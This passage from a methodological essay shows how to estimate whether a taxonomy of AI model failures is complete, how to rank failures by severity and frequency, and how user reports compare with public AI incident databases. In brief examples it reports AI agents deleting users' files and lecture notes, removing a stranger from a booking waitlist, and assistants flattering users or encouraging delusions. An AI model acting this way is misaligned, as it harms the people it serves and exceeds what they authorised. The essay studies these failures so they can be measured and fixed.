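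The test also shows why a long wait since the last discovery is a poor reason to stop. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path, although the estimated wait for the next one was only a minute and a half. At 24 hours, it had found a new path 31 seconds earlier, but the estimated wait had risen to 15 minutes. Similarly, a run of 100 reports without a new category may just be due to chance.

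### A published claim of saturation

Wang and colleagues describe their taxonomy of 12 failure modes as saturated. They base this on the check described earlier, in which they found 23 missed incidents among 280 unselected records, and all 23 fit existing modes.

Twenty-three missed incidents is a small sample. Finding that none of them needed a new mode is consistent, at the usual 95 percent level, with up to about 12 percent of missed incidents needing one. If q is the share that need a new mode, the chance that none of the 23 would is (1 − q)^23, which falls to 5 percent when q is about 12 percent. At the same rate of discovery, the 2,495 unselected records that were not screened would contain about 205 more qualifying incidents, of which up to about 25 could need a new mode.

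To lower that limit to 1 percent, Wang and colleagues would have needed about 300 missed incidents with no new mode among them. At a rate of 23 missed incidents per 280 records, they would have had to screen about 3,650 records, more than were available.

Good-Turing and Chao1 don't help here, because the smallest of the 12 modes already has 38 incidents. With no mode seen only once, Good-Turing estimates a zero chance of a new mode and Chao1 estimates a total of 12. These results mainly reflect how broad the modes are, because Wang and colleagues had merged and redefined them until they covered the incidents. Applying the estimates to narrower groups, made before the final merging, would be more informative. *Big Meaning* (2025), a study of coding large collections of text with AI, used very specific codes and did not come close to saturation, but it suggests that the number of codes might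 have levelled off if they had been broader.

Wang and colleagues also note that none of their incidents involve an agent acting for several people whose interests conflict, such as one assistant arranging a sale for both the buyer and the seller. They think this case is the most likely to require a new mode, but rereading the existing incidents could not show whether it does.

### What makes a collection look more complete than it is

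Good-Turing and Chao1 assume that reports are independent draws from an unchanging source, but reports about AI assistants often are not. For instance, if a campaign about one well-known failure produced 200 of the 600 reports, only 400 would be ordinary reports. The chance that the next ordinary report needs a new category would be 9/400, or 2.25 percent, not 1.5 percent.

Duplicates also distort the counts. If the daughter and the pharmacist in the invented medicine case both reported the doubled tablets, and the collector failed to link their accounts, a category seen once would appear to have two reports. That would leave eight categories seen once and seven seen twice, lowering the Chao1 total from about 47 to 45.

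Changes to the assistant are harder to allow for. In the fuzzing test, a forecast made after ten minutes predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7 percent of the program's statements by 15 minutes, but the true figure was 83.3 percent. *STADS* attributes the jump to the fuzzer's changing choice of inputs. The parallel is rough, but an assistant that gains access to users' email could also start producing failures that earlier reports gave no reason to expect.

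Coders can cause the same problem by putting unfamiliar cases into old categories. In the example of 600 reports, if they had put five of the nine single cases into larger existing categories, there would be 35 categories, with four seen once and six seen twice. The Good-Turing estimate would fall to 0.7 percent and the Chao1 total to about 36. The collection would look almost complete because the coders had absorbed most of the single cases, which are evidence that categories are still missing.

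Neither estimate covers failures that users can't recognise or aren't willing to report, just as the estimates in *STADS* don't cover inputs that the fuzzer can't generate. Calculator hacking, for example, could be absent from a million reports and would not be among the seven missing categories in the Chao1 estimate.

### Deciding when to stop

Before they begin, researchers should decide what chance of the next report revealing a new category they will accept, so that they don't stop just because they are tired or out of time. At a limit of 0.5 percent, a collection of 600 reports could have at most three categories with only one report each. Researchers should also publish n, S, f₁ and f₂, which fit on one line and let readers check a claim of saturation.

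Researchers should then apply the limit separately to each group of users and type of task, because an overall figure can hide a large gap. For example, suppose programmers supplied 550 of the 600 reports and three of the nine single cases, while people managing medicines supplied the other 50 reports and six single cases. The estimate would be about 0.5 percent for programmers but 12 percent for people managing medicines, so the next hundred interviews should be with the second group. Van Rijnsoever similarly advises researchers to identify such groups and to treat any source that has unique information as its own group.

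Researchers should also deliberately look for odd cases, for instance by asking pharmacists or support staff for the strangest failure they have seen. These cases should count towards the taxonomy but not towards f₁ or n, because Good-Turing works only for reports that were not chosen for being unusual.

Coders need an "unclassified" bin so they do not have to force a strange report into an existing category. They should count each distinct failure in the bin as a category seen once, and reread the bin regularly for cases that belong together. Van Rijnsoever recommends looking critically at any code that remains unique after a lot of sampling, but adds that it may just be rare.

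After a major release, or when an assistant gains new tools or a new group of users, researchers should reopen the taxonomy and start a new count. If the first 300 reports after a release all fit the existing categories, up to about 1 percent of later reports could still require a new one. A team that cannot keep coding every report can code a random sample between releases, provided someone still reads every report of serious harm.

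## Ranking failures by severity and frequency

Once researchers have categorized failures, a developer has to decide which to fix first. The number of reports is a poor guide because it doesn't measure harm, and it depends on how much people use the assistant for each task and how many of them notice and report a failure, as well as on how often the assistant fails.

Drug regulators have the same difficulty. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in young people, notes that the US database of side-effect reports has no reliable count of the people exposed to each drug. Researchers therefore cannot use it to calculate how often a side effect occurs.

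To rank failures, researchers have to estimate severity and frequency separately before combining them.

### Choosing a severity scale

Raters need a description of each level, because words like "serious" mean different things to different people. This is one possible scale for AI assistants:

| Level | Worst consequence for any one person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few minutes lost | Assistant ignores a formatting instruction |
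| 2 | Hours lost, or a cost the person can easily bear | Student has to replace an invented source |
| 3 | Days of work lost, or a cost that causes hardship | Agent deletes files that have no backup |
| 4 | Hospital treatment, or loss of a job, home or close relationship | User resigns on the strength of flattering advice |
| 5 | Death or permanent disability | Altered dose causes a fatal bleed |

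Some of these comparisons are debatable, so a team should settle them before it starts rating. Losing a home, for instance, may be worse than a night in hospital.

The person affected knows what a loss meant to them, but an expert may recognise a danger they missed. They can also disagree, as users and experts did about effects on task performance in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Applying the Critical Incident Technique*. It is sensible to have reporters describe the consequences and trained raters assign the severity level.

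The SketchUp experiment in *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems* offers a procedure for training raters. Two expert designers and an intermediate user discussed 15 problems together, rated ten more separately and compared their answers, then rated the remaining 70 alone. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently several people score the same items, was 0.82 across all 95 problems. The researchers used the median of the three ratings to limit the effect of outliers.

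When a failure is rare and serious, the rater who disagrees with the others may be right. If two raters give an altered dose a 2 and a pharmacist gives it a 5, the median is 2. A team should record the highest rating along with the median and discuss any large gap between them.

### Severity ratings from a language model

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the harm in each case in the AI Incident Database. The scale in the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* covers 13 types of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm, with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic.

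*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described an earlier version with ten types. One request to the model summarised the incident and identified the harms, and a second rated their severity. The second request left out commentary from the original reports, which had contributed to errors. Spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

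*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Incident Tracker, 2026) describes a later pilot that compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. The experts rated each incident for ten types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. Their agreement was only 0.31 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and a score at that level is conventionally called "fair".

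Several models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. That is a low bar, and a consensus is probably easier to match than one person's first opinion. The pilot also covered only 10 types of harm, while the tracker now has 13.

The tracker's design has other limits. It rates single incidents, so it does not capture harm that builds up across many events. The "negligible" rating includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated, so a count of negligible cases is not a count of minor harms. One incident can also appear under several harm types.

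The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Incident Timeline* can sort incidents by their highest rating in any category. But Mylius did not claim that levels are equivalent across categories, so a level 4 for privacy may be a very different loss from a level 4 for physical harm.

Language models can also cluster their ratings in a narrow part of the scale. This would matter most at the top, where rating a potentially fatal failure one level too low could send it to the ordinary queue. A team that uses a model to rate reports should have people read every report in the top two levels and a random sample of the rest.

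### Actual harm and plausible harm

Fitts and Jones describe two bomber crews that each misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet, but only one crew hit the ground. A scale based on actual harm would rate the two errors very differently, even though the next pilot to make that mistake could have either outcome.

Ratings of plausible harm avoid this dependence on luck, but they can easily be too high, because a rater with enough imagination can connect almost any wrong answer to a death. One way to limit this is to rate the worst harm that would follow in at least one case in 1,000. Raters still have to guess that probability, but they can explain their guess and others can challenge it.

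*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats near-miss reporting and mandatory reporting thresholds as choices that depend on a system's purpose. A threshold that counts only actual harm would exclude a case in which a daughter catches an assistant's error in her mother's medicine schedule before it causes harm. That may be reasonable for deciding who owes compensation, but it would discard a useful warning.

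Researchers should record actual and plausible harm in separate columns and rank failures by plausible harm. The record of actual harm shows how far the evidence supports each estimate of plausible harm.

### How scoring formulas bury rare failures

Akers and colleagues combined severity and frequency by adding two ratings and subtracting one:

score = impact + frequency − 1

Impact runs from 1, a minor annoyance that users easily work around, to 5, a "showstopper" that stops the work, loses data or produces a wrong result that nobody notices. Frequency runs from 1, a problem that fewer than one in 100 users will meet in an average session, to 5, a problem that everyone will meet. Scores of 5 or more count as severe.

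An extremely rare showstopper scores 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, and a minor annoyance that everyone meets scores 1 + 5 − 1 = 5, so the formula labels both severe and ranks them as equally urgent.

Ranking problems by severity and frequency was reasonable for a drawing program, where the worst outcome was lost work. But the frequency scale is much too coarse for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, because a failure that affects one user in 200 and one that affects one in 200,000 both score 1.

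Engineers have long used a similar formula in failure mode and effects analysis, a method for listing how a product or process could fail. They rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 on severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

Quality Digest (2020) gives an example with two manufacturing faults:

| Fault | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
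|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can kill the customer | 10 | 8 | 3 | 240 |
| Causes minor annoyance | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

Inspectors will catch most of the dangerous items before shipment, but those they miss can be lethal. A rarer lethal fault, with an occurrence rating of 1, would rank even lower because the product of its ratings would be 30, an eighth of the annoyance's score.

The deeper objection is that the ratings are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but don't define the distance between ranks. Quality Digest explains that multiplication needs that distance to be defined. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad.

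When a team ranks failures by multiplying severity by frequency, the numbers it assigns to the severity levels can decide the ranking. Suppose a fatal failure scores 5 out of 5 for severity and 1 for frequency, while a mild one scores 2 and 3. Their products are 5 and 6, so the mild failure ranks first. The team could just as validly number the five severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, since their order stays the same. The products would then be 16 and 6, and the fatal failure would rank first.

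*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". The car industry has since replaced the risk priority number (RPN) with a rating called action priority, according to VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023).

### Rules that keep serious failures in view

A severity threshold ranks every failure above a certain severity first, however rare it seems. In *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*, a study of how hospitals manage experimental drugs, the team treated every potential failure with the top severity rating as high risk, regardless of the product of its ratings. The older car industry rules had a similar override for severities of 9 and 10.

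The threshold works best when the harm is irreversible and only one or two reports exist. Any estimate of frequency would then be little more than a guess, and someone could die before there is a better one.

However, ranking strictly by severity can give too little weight to frequency. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, favours combining the three ratings into a code, with severity as the first digit, and sorting by that code. One reader objected that 811 would then outrank 799, although the second failure is only one level less severe and is far more common and harder to detect. Another described companies that keep spending money on work at 1,000 feet, where the controls are already effective, while work at ten feet produces 60 incidents a month.

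A two-way grid avoids arithmetic altogether. The team decides in advance what it will do about each combination of severity and frequency, as in this invented example:

| Severity | Under 1 per million conversations, or unknown | 1 to 100 per million | Over 100 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | Investigate within a day | Fix before the next release | Suspend the feature |
| 3 | Review monthly | Fix in the next release | Fix now |
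| 1–2 | Record | Record | Fix when convenient |

A grid of severity against frequency is most useful when many people have to make consistent decisions from rough figures. It lets the team treat an unknown frequency as a reason to investigate, whereas a formula forces somebody to invent a number. However, a grid doesn't rank failures within the same cell, and nearly identical failures get different treatment if they fall on either side of a boundary.

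Expected harm replaces the ratings with real quantities:

expected harm = number of cases × average harm per case

Multiplying frequency by severity is the best rule when the harms share a unit and the data are good. Suppose one failure wastes five minutes in 1 percent of conversations, and another wastes ten hours in one conversation in 50,000. Per million conversations, the small failure wastes about 830 hours and the large one wastes 200. A developer who wants to save users' time should therefore fix the small one first, although a ranking by severity alone would put the large one first.

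The calculation is harder when the harms include both lost time and lost lives. William Levinson, commenting on Wheeler's column, suggested assigning a very high cost to threats to life and giving optimistic, likely and pessimistic figures. Rare failures need these ranges because a single figure hides how little anyone knows about them. The price put on a life can determine the whole ranking, so the team should publish it.

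### Getting frequencies from usage logs

A developer can estimate frequency by searching a sample of its logs and dividing the cases it finds by the number of users, conversations or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) published such estimates in October 2025:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
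| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including suicidal thoughts and implicit signs |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first two rows at 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice.

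Small measurement errors matter a great deal at rates this low. If a detector wrongly flagged seven in every 10,000 users, it would produce a figure of 0.07 percent even if nobody had psychosis or mania. OpenAI acknowledges that finding enough true cases means accepting some false positives, and warns that its estimates may change materially.

These are also estimates of how many users show signs of distress, and a distressed user may still get a good answer. Calculating the failure rate would require knowing how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI says an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent, but does not give the rate before or after. Its test score of 92 percent comes from deliberately hard cases, so it does not represent ordinary use.

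Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring what the assistant did. They found severe potential to distort reality in one in 1,300 Claude conversations. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* gives the other rates as one in 2,100 for distorted value judgments, one in 6,000 for distorted actions, and one in 50 to 70 for milder forms.

These rates should not go in the same ranking as OpenAI's without conversion, because they are shares of conversations and OpenAI's are shares of weekly users. The conversion is uncertain. If someone has ten conversations a week and each carries an independent risk of one in 1,300, the chance of at least one such conversation in a year is about 33 percent. But *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* reports that the patterns most often involve people who repeatedly seek Claude's guidance, so the cases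 are probably concentrated among fewer users than this calculation implies.

Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports more recent OpenAI figures, which cover use rather than failures. It says that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2 percent use the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. For the rate of a failure that develops in long sessions, that small group is a better denominator than all teenage users.

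### Comparing shares of reports

Outside researchers usually have no logs. They can still ask whether a failure makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one model, using a method that Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed for drug safety. The proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

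Here a is the number of reports of the failure on the model of interest, and b is the number of other reports on that model. The letters c and d are the same counts for all other models.

Suppose 30 of 2,000 reports on one model describe false promises to escalate a complaint, compared with 40 of 8,000 on the others. The shares are 1.5 and 0.5 percent, so the ratio is 3.0. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual thresholds for a signal worth investigating as a ratio of at least 2, a chi-square statistic of at least 4 and at least three reports. Chi-square measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. Here it is about 22, so the example comfortably meets all three thresholds.

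The model can have a ratio of 3.0 and still draw fewer reports of false promises per conversation than its rivals. If the model and its rivals each had 100 million conversations, for example, the model would have 0.3 reports of false promises per million and the rivals 0.4. The model's ratio is high because users report far fewer of its other failures, not because it fails three times as often.

Fixing an unrelated fault can also raise the ratio. If the developer fixed a bug that caused 1,000 of the model's 2,000 reports, false promises would make up 3 percent of the remaining reports and the ratio would double to 6.0.

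Cutroneo and colleagues therefore recommend the method for initial screening, followed by a careful reading of the cases. Evans and colleagues applied the method to British data and found 481 signals. They classified 70 percent as known side effects and 13 percent as probably due to the patient's illness, and judged that the other 17 percent, or about 82, needed further evaluation. AI reports would include a group similar to the signals probably due to illness, since some people turn to an assistant because they are already in distress.

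Another limitation is that the three-report minimum excludes a failure that has killed one person but generated only one report, so researchers still need a severity threshold.

### How publicity distorts the ratio

News coverage can change both the number of reports and what they describe. In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) compared reports of side effects before and after the media reported patients' complaints.

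Reports averaged six a month before any coverage and 79 a month during the four months of television stories. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the programmes had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month, or from roughly 7 to 30 percent of all reports. If the share of such reports for other medicines had stayed the same, the proportional reporting ratio would have risen to about 4.5 times its earlier value, even though the medicine had not changed.

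MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise in reports to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects are more likely to experience them or to blame the drug for ordinary symptoms. Some of the extra reports may have been genuine, as may some of those that follow news stories about AI failures.

Publicity about one failure can also hide another. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a news story prompts 1,500 extra reports about a different fault in the same model. False promises would then account for 30 of 3,500 reports, and their ratio would fall from 3.0 to 1.7, below the usual threshold. Researchers should calculate the ratio with and without the reports that followed major coverage.

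### Five failures under three rules

The next example uses invented figures to show how much the choice of ranking rule matters. Severity is the level of plausible harm on the scale above. Each death counts as a cost of $10 million, and the central figure for altered doses assumes that one in 500 is fatal.

| Failure | Severity | Cases per million conversations | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
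| Ignored formatting instruction | 1 | 20,000 (10,000–40,000) | $1 ($0.50–$2) |
| Invented source | 2 | 2,000 (1,000–4,000) | $15 ($5–$50) |
| Deleted files | 3 | 50 (20–100) | $1,000 ($300–$3,000) |
| Encouraged delusion | 5 | 20 (5–100) | $10,000 ($2,000–$50,000) |
| Altered dose | 5 | 0.5 (0.1–5) | $20,000 ($2,000–$200,000) |

For the product rule, a frequency below one case per million conversations scores 1, and each tenfold step adds a point, up to 5 for frequencies above 1,000 per million. The threshold rule moves both level 5 failures to the top and otherwise keeps the order of the products. The last column ranks the failures by expected cost per million conversations.

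| Failure | Severity × frequency | Severity threshold | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged delusion | 1st (15) | 1st | 1st ($200,000) |
| Invented source | 2nd (10) | 3rd | 3rd ($30,000) |
| Deleted files | 3rd (9) | 4th | 2nd ($50,000) |
| Ignored formatting instruction | Joint 4th (5) | 5th | 4th ($20,000) |
| Altered dose | Joint 4th (5) | 2nd | 5th ($10,000) |

Encouraging users' delusions ranks first under every ranking rule, so the team can start work on it before deciding which rule is best. The order of deleted files and invented sources depends on the rule, but the estimates of their expected harm overlap so much that the order means little.

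The altered dose changes rank the most between methods. It ties with ignored formatting under the product rule, ranks second under the threshold, and ranks last by expected cost. Its expected cost could be anywhere from $200 to $1 million per million conversations, by far the widest range relative to the central estimate. If one altered dose in 50 were fatal instead of one in 500, the central estimate would be $100,000 and the failure would also rank second by expected cost.

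The team could narrow that range with a small test by measuring failures per schedule requested instead of per conversation. Suppose users ask for a medicine schedule in only 100 of every million conversations. Half a case per million conversations is then one wrong schedule in 200, and a test with 1,000 discharge letters should produce about five errors. The failure would then score 5 for frequency and 25 overall, the highest possible product. The total harm is the same on either measure, but someone about to ask for a schedule faces a risk of one in 200.

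## How user reports compare with AI incident databases

Researchers can compare the user reports they have collected and ranked with other people's records. Three public databases collect AI incidents, mainly from the news, while complaint files and support groups hold accounts directly from the people affected. The databases usually have better public evidence for each case, and they include people who never used the system. But they contain few ordinary failures of AI assistants and rarely show the exchange between the user and the assistant.

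### How an event enters each source

Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and the AI Incident Database encourages people to do so even if they are unsure whether it qualifies. Human editors then decide. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give them five questions:

1. Did a specific event take place?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
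3. Did that system help cause the event?
4. Did it cause harm, or come credibly close to doing so?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The harm need not be catastrophic. A court filing that a lawyer later corrects may qualify, but ordinary downtime, annoyance and wrong answers that nobody relied on usually don't. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. It qualifies if a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, but usually doesn't if a robot detects its own dangerous movement and shuts down.

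Each incident in the database links to one or more source documents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) covered 962 incidents with 4,743 documents, or about five each. To establish a new incident, editors prefer a public primary document, such as a court filing, followed by independent journalism and then specialised or local sources. Critical-incident studies start from users' own accounts, but the database's editors rank first-hand social media posts last and should use one only if it is the sole direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it.

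Wang and colleagues counted 1,505 incidents in the database on 17 June 2026. Editors record the alleged developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved, and can add labels from optional taxonomies. The MIT tracker uses the same records for its severity ratings, so it is not an independent source of incidents.

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository, or AIAAIC, held 2,249 records on the same day. Its curators work by hand from public sources. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* quotes the repository's definition of an incident, which requires that the event "becomes public". The definition therefore excludes failures that stay private, however serious they are. The repository also covers controversies, and its team has developed a taxonomy of nine types of harm.

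Longpre and colleagues found that AIAAIC's submission form requires nine of its ten fields and does not allow anonymous reports. The AI Incident Database's form requires seven of 19 fields and allows anonymous reports.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a third database, the largely automatic AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards irrelevant groups, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause harm. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Another model summarises the event and adds labels such as the type of harm and the people affected. The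 OECD does not verify the articles.

*AIM*, the public page of the OECD's incident monitor, listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026, more than 12 times as many as the AI Incident Database had in June. Much of the difference probably comes from what the monitor accepts. Seventeen consecutive entries from 9 and 10 November include Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts and a forecast that AI will eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years. The monitor's models labelled both as hazards. Only one of the 17 describes an assistant failing its user.

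Consumer agencies, developers' support desks and support groups receive accounts closer to raw user reports, since people can complain to them without first attracting a journalist's interest. Outsiders can rarely read companies' user complaints and bug reports, which McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, calls "incident analogues" because they serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without using the words "harm" or "incident".

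The Human Line Project's collection, which Morrin and colleagues analysed, is the best-documented set of reports from a support group. The group exists to help people emotionally harmed by chatbots, so someone whose agent deleted a folder would have no reason to write to it. Allan Brooks's emails to OpenAI show that support staff may treat a serious report as a request for technical help.

### The sources side by side

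The last column describes a collection that follows the procedures in the earlier sections.

| | AI Incident Database and AIAAIC | OECD monitor | Complaint and support-group files | Designed user collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices | Mostly journalists, courts, regulators and researchers | News outlets | People affected and their families | Users, families and professionals such as pharmacists |
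| Threshold | Alleged harm or near harm; AIAAIC adds public controversies | Actual or plausible harm in the news | Someone is upset enough to write | A clear difference to the outcome |
| Near misses | Yes, with restrictions | Yes, mixed with forecasts and policy disputes | Probably few | Yes, in a separate file |
| Transcripts | Only what the sources published | Only what news articles quoted | Sometimes | Requested, with settings and logs |
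| Verification | People check the sources but do not investigate the event | None by OECD | Usually none | Comparison with logs, at least for a sample |
| Denominator | None | None | None, unless the developer keeps the file | Developer's usage logs, a panel or diaries |
| Delay | Weeks to years | One to four days after the news | Days to months | From minutes to a year |
| Typical bias | Dramatic and well-publicised events | Whatever the news covers heavily | The file-keeper's own subject | People who notice a failure and hear of the study |

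News stories can enter the AI Incident Database years after they are published. Its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed two stories added in the same week of mid-September 2026, one from that August and the other from October 2022. A count of recent incidents can therefore keep rising for years after the events.

The OECD monitor is faster, but it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, so a lawsuit filed months after a death could be recorded as a second incident.

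### How much the databases miss

Researchers can estimate how many events are missing from two incomplete lists by checking how many events appear on both. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. If few do, the lake probably holds many more fish than they have caught.

Wang and colleagues looked for incidents with "agent" in the title. They found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, of which six were in both, so the two databases together held 30 different incidents. AIAAIC had six of the 16 incidents in the other database, or 37.5 percent. If it had the same share of all such incidents, the total would be 20/0.375, or about 53. A standard correction for small samples, the Chapman estimator, lowers this slightly:

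(20 + 1)(16 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 = 50

About 20 incidents would then be missing from both databases. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only six matches, and a 95 percent interval for the total runs from the 30 incidents already seen to about 70.

The method assumes that appearing in one list makes an event no more likely to appear in the other. That assumption fails for these databases because both draw on the news. Suppose that 100 agent failures became public, 40 through national coverage and 60 through small local outlets. If each database picks up half of the national cases and 5 percent of the local ones, it holds 23. About ten cases will be in both, so the method gives a total of 52, about half the true number. The estimate of 50 is therefore too low.

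Matching by title can make the estimated total too high. AIAAIC's title for the Replit deletion is "AI coding assistant deletes company database", which does not contain the word "agent". If the other database had called the same system an agent, the event would have seemed to be missing from AIAAIC. If three of the ten unmatched records in the AI Incident Database were in AIAAIC under such titles, AIAAIC's list would grow to 23, the overlap would grow to nine, and the estimated total would fall to about 40.

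A wider search in the same study shows that the method is fragile. Using product names and tags as well as titles, Wang and colleagues found 979 records but only 29 duplicates. The same calculation then gives a total of about 7,000 incidents, of which the search found 950. This estimate is unreliable. The product names came from AIAAIC's records, so the search may have worked less well in the other database, and if the team missed as many duplicates as it found, the estimate would be roughly twice as high as it should be. Taken at face value, the first overlap suggests that the two databases hold 60 percent of the relevant incidents, and the second suggests about 14 percent. The AI Incident Database carries a warning that its records can't be used to work out the total number of incidents.

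Neither estimate covers failures that never became public. A collection of user reports could help because it doesn't depend on the news. Researchers would search the databases for each serious incident that users reported. If four of 200 appeared, the databases would hold about 2 percent of the serious failures that users report, with a plausible range of 1 to 5 percent. The researchers would have to leave out reports that people filed after seeing their own case in the news.

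Researchers can also compare the two sets of categories. Users may be unable to see a kind of failure that is common in the databases but absent from a collection of user reports. If a category is common only in user reports, those failures may be too dull for journalists to cover or impossible to prove.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

Counts of database incidents, like counts of user reports, depend on how much people use AI and how readily they report harm. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) add that the databases are more likely to include sudden, dramatic events reported in English than slow or widespread harm.

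Their own example shows that the number of records can be a poor measure of the number of cases. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged US users' suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The two matching records for 2024 covered two cases, while the twelve for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

Of the 12 records, six described individuals, three described safety tests, and three were broader accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. That statement probably accounts for most of the very large total. A developer who saw only that matching records had risen from two to 12 would learn almost nothing about whether chatbots had become more dangerous.

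Mengesha and colleagues use database counts as a minimum and estimate the total from other sources. They then compare the growth in harm with the growth in use, and give no verdict when the evidence is too weak. This is a sensible use of the databases if the recorded cases are real and of the kind being counted. A safety test with no actual user, for example, shows that a model can fail but does not add to the minimum number of people harmed.

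### What the records leave out

Wang and colleagues found that neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC records several facts about the interaction:

- how independently the agent was working
- how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm
- whether it had to stop for approval at any point
- whether anyone could undo the result
- who bore the consequences

The AI Incident Database has a field for the people harmed, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that the database's optional taxonomies partly cover autonomy and causes. The OECD monitor also gives many entries an autonomy level. But these labels don't record the sequence of events. When Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, the monitor's models labelled the incident "low-action autonomy", with a human in the loop, although the entry doesn't show whether he had approved the deletion.

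The AI Incident Database's *GMF* describes a scheme for labelling goals, methods and technical failures. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" because news reports often lack technical information. Few incidents have these labels. Only 18 have "chatbot" as a known goal, and 68 have the most common known failure, a system's inability to handle unfamiliar cases.

The databases also lack the user's exact request, the model's settings and the full conversation, unless a source has published them. Those details are needed to distinguish a copying error from bad medical advice, or an agent that ignored an instruction from one that never received it. Editors of the AI Incident Database aim for a description of about 500 characters, which is less than many users would need to explain what they had asked for.

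Developers have much of this information but rarely add it to incident databases. Ezell and colleagues note that outsiders cannot analyse incidents when companies keep the detailed records private. The AI Incident Database tried to collect official responses from developers and deployers, but according to *From Incidents to Insights* it has recorded very few. *The Agent Incident Registry* proposes a separate register that requires details of how an agent failed, but it also relies on disclosed information.

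### What the databases do better

Readers can check the editors' summary in a database entry against its linked sources, such as court filings or news stories. Most user reports have to remain confidential, so outsiders must trust the researchers' account of them. However, the AI Incident Database records public allegations without judging them, so its entries are not findings of fact.

Journalists, courts and regulators can also expose failures that users missed or would prefer to hide. Wang and colleagues cite an A$440,000 report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department. It contained invented academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. A survey of the consultants who used the AI tool might never have revealed this case.

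The databases include many people whom a survey of users would miss because they never used the assistant. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. An AI agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place. In August 2026, Australia's public broadcaster reported that an AI tool used by Rebecca Green's doctor to write up medical appointments had falsely recorded that she took illegal drugs.

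Databases also cover deliberate misuse, which the people responsible have strong reason not to report. Of five incidents on the AI Incident Database's front page in September 2026, four concerned people misusing AI, including a police lieutenant who had tracked his estranged wife with a licence-plate reader, and the fifth was Green's. That mix includes few relevant cases for anyone studying how assistants fail their users, but misuse matters at least as much as those failures to a government deciding which harms to regulate.

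### Official reporting duties in late 2026

Laws can require companies to report failures that no journalist has heard about, but so far they cover only very serious ones. The EU's AI Act applies to a "serious incident". Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, sets out the four outcomes that qualify, whether the system caused them directly or indirectly:

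- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

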